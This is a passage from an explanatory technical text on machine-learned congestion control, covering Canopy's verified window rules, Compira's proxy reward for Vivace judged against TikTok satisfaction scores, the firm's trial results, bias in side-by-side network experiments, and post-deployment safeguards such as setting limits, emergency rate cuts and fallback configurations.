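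Yang and colleagues wanted Canopy to maximise Orca's reward while provably keeping their two window rules. This constrained problem was hard to solve, so they added a measure of compliance to the reward, with a weight of 0.25. To compute it during training, a verifier takes a range of possible delays, works out the range of windows the neural network could choose in response, and measures how much of that range the rules allow. Raising the weight to 0.5 cut delay by 32% and utilisation by 8.2%. With the original weight, the verifier could prove that Canopy kept the high-delay rule at 50 to 66% of steps, at least twice Orca's share.

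A controller that complies perfectly could still maintain a standing queue. The high-delay rule forbids enlarging the window but doesn't require shrinking it, so a sender that keeps its window at 500 packets on the example link obeys the rule.

### A deliberate proxy in live service

Sometimes a designer knows the true objective but can't measure it soon enough to train on it. Compira Labs had this problem with TikTok's daily satisfaction scores, which reflect things like stalled videos. The scores came too slowly for the cloud program that tunes the firm's version of Vivace, so Cohen and colleagues, who work for the firm, built a substitute reward from network measurements, including average download throughput and median RTT.

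A four-week test of Compira's system in one Southeast Asian country used more than 20 servers that each delivered over 200 million videos a day. Some servers ran Compira's system and others at the same sites ran BBR, with the same mix of requests. Compira's system had higher throughput and slightly lower RTTs than BBR.

The daily scores are the more important check because they are what the program was trying to improve. As Compira's system spread to more servers, the delivery network's scores improved relative to the national average, and they kept improving after the rollout ended. This is good evidence that the proxy kept tracking the real goal, though it is weaker than a side-by-side test because other things may have changed over those months. Training can break the correlation between the proxy and the goal, so designers should recalculate it as the settings change.

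The firm's other trials used rewards suited to each service. Rebuffering is the time a viewer spends waiting for a video to resume.

| Service | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TV streaming, two Latin American countries | CUBIC | Share of viewing time spent rebuffering fell by 24% and 29% |
| Game downloads, North America | BBR | Median download time more than halved, with no harm to RTT |
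| Video on demand, Middle East | BBR | Share of viewing time spent rebuffering fell by 32%; RTT was lower up to the 75th percentile and higher above it |
| Uploads from a moving car, Asia | CUBIC | Median RTT fell from 228 to 70 ms; throughput fell by 5% on average and 32% at the median |

For video on demand, the median RTT improved but the longest delays got worse, because the system allowed longer queues to speed up large downloads. A reviewer therefore needs to see the 95th percentile. All these figures come from the firm, which has a commercial interest in them.

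Side-by-side tests are also less reliable when both groups share a congested link. In *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) ran ten connections over one laboratory link, some using BBR and the rest CUBIC. Each algorithm appeared far better than the other when only a few connections used it, but throughput was the same whether all ten used BBR or all ten used CUBIC.

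A later experiment with Netflix limited video bitrates on two similar congested links, for 95% of the traffic on one and 5% on the other. Within each link, the limited traffic seemed to have about 5% lower throughput and a slightly higher minimum RTT. Comparing the two links showed that the limit had raised throughput by 12% and cut the minimum RTT by 24%. Comparisons within each link did not show this improvement because the limited and unlimited traffic waited in the same queue.

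A standing queue could go unnoticed in the same way, because it would delay the old controller's packets as much as the new one's. The effect on Compira's results depends on how often its users shared a bottleneck with BBR users, which the trials didn't measure. Spang and colleagues recommend measuring at each stage of a gradual rollout, or switching all traffic back and forth between the two controllers.

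### Safeguards after deployment

Compira also limits the damage that a bad setting can do:

- **Limits on the settings.** The cloud program can't lower Vivace's loss penalty below a fixed minimum. Cohen and colleagues chose the permitted settings through controlled experiments, partly to protect other traffic. A minimum for the loss penalty wouldn't prevent a standing queue in a deep buffer, so a designer should set one for the delay penalty as well.
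- **Emergency rate cuts.** The sender cuts its rate sharply if loss is high (above 10%, for example), if latency is excessive, or if it sends much faster than data arrives. The thresholds are high enough that this rarely happens. On the example link, a steady window of 500 packets causes no loss, so only the latency threshold could catch it.
- **A fallback configuration.** If the reward stays below its average, or loss and latency are unusually high, the program returns to settings that have worked acceptably on many networks, and learning restarts from there. The direct check on latency matters because a flawed reward could stay high while the queue grew.

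If the cloud program fails, each server keeps its last settings. The emergency cuts run on the server itself, so they still work during an outage.
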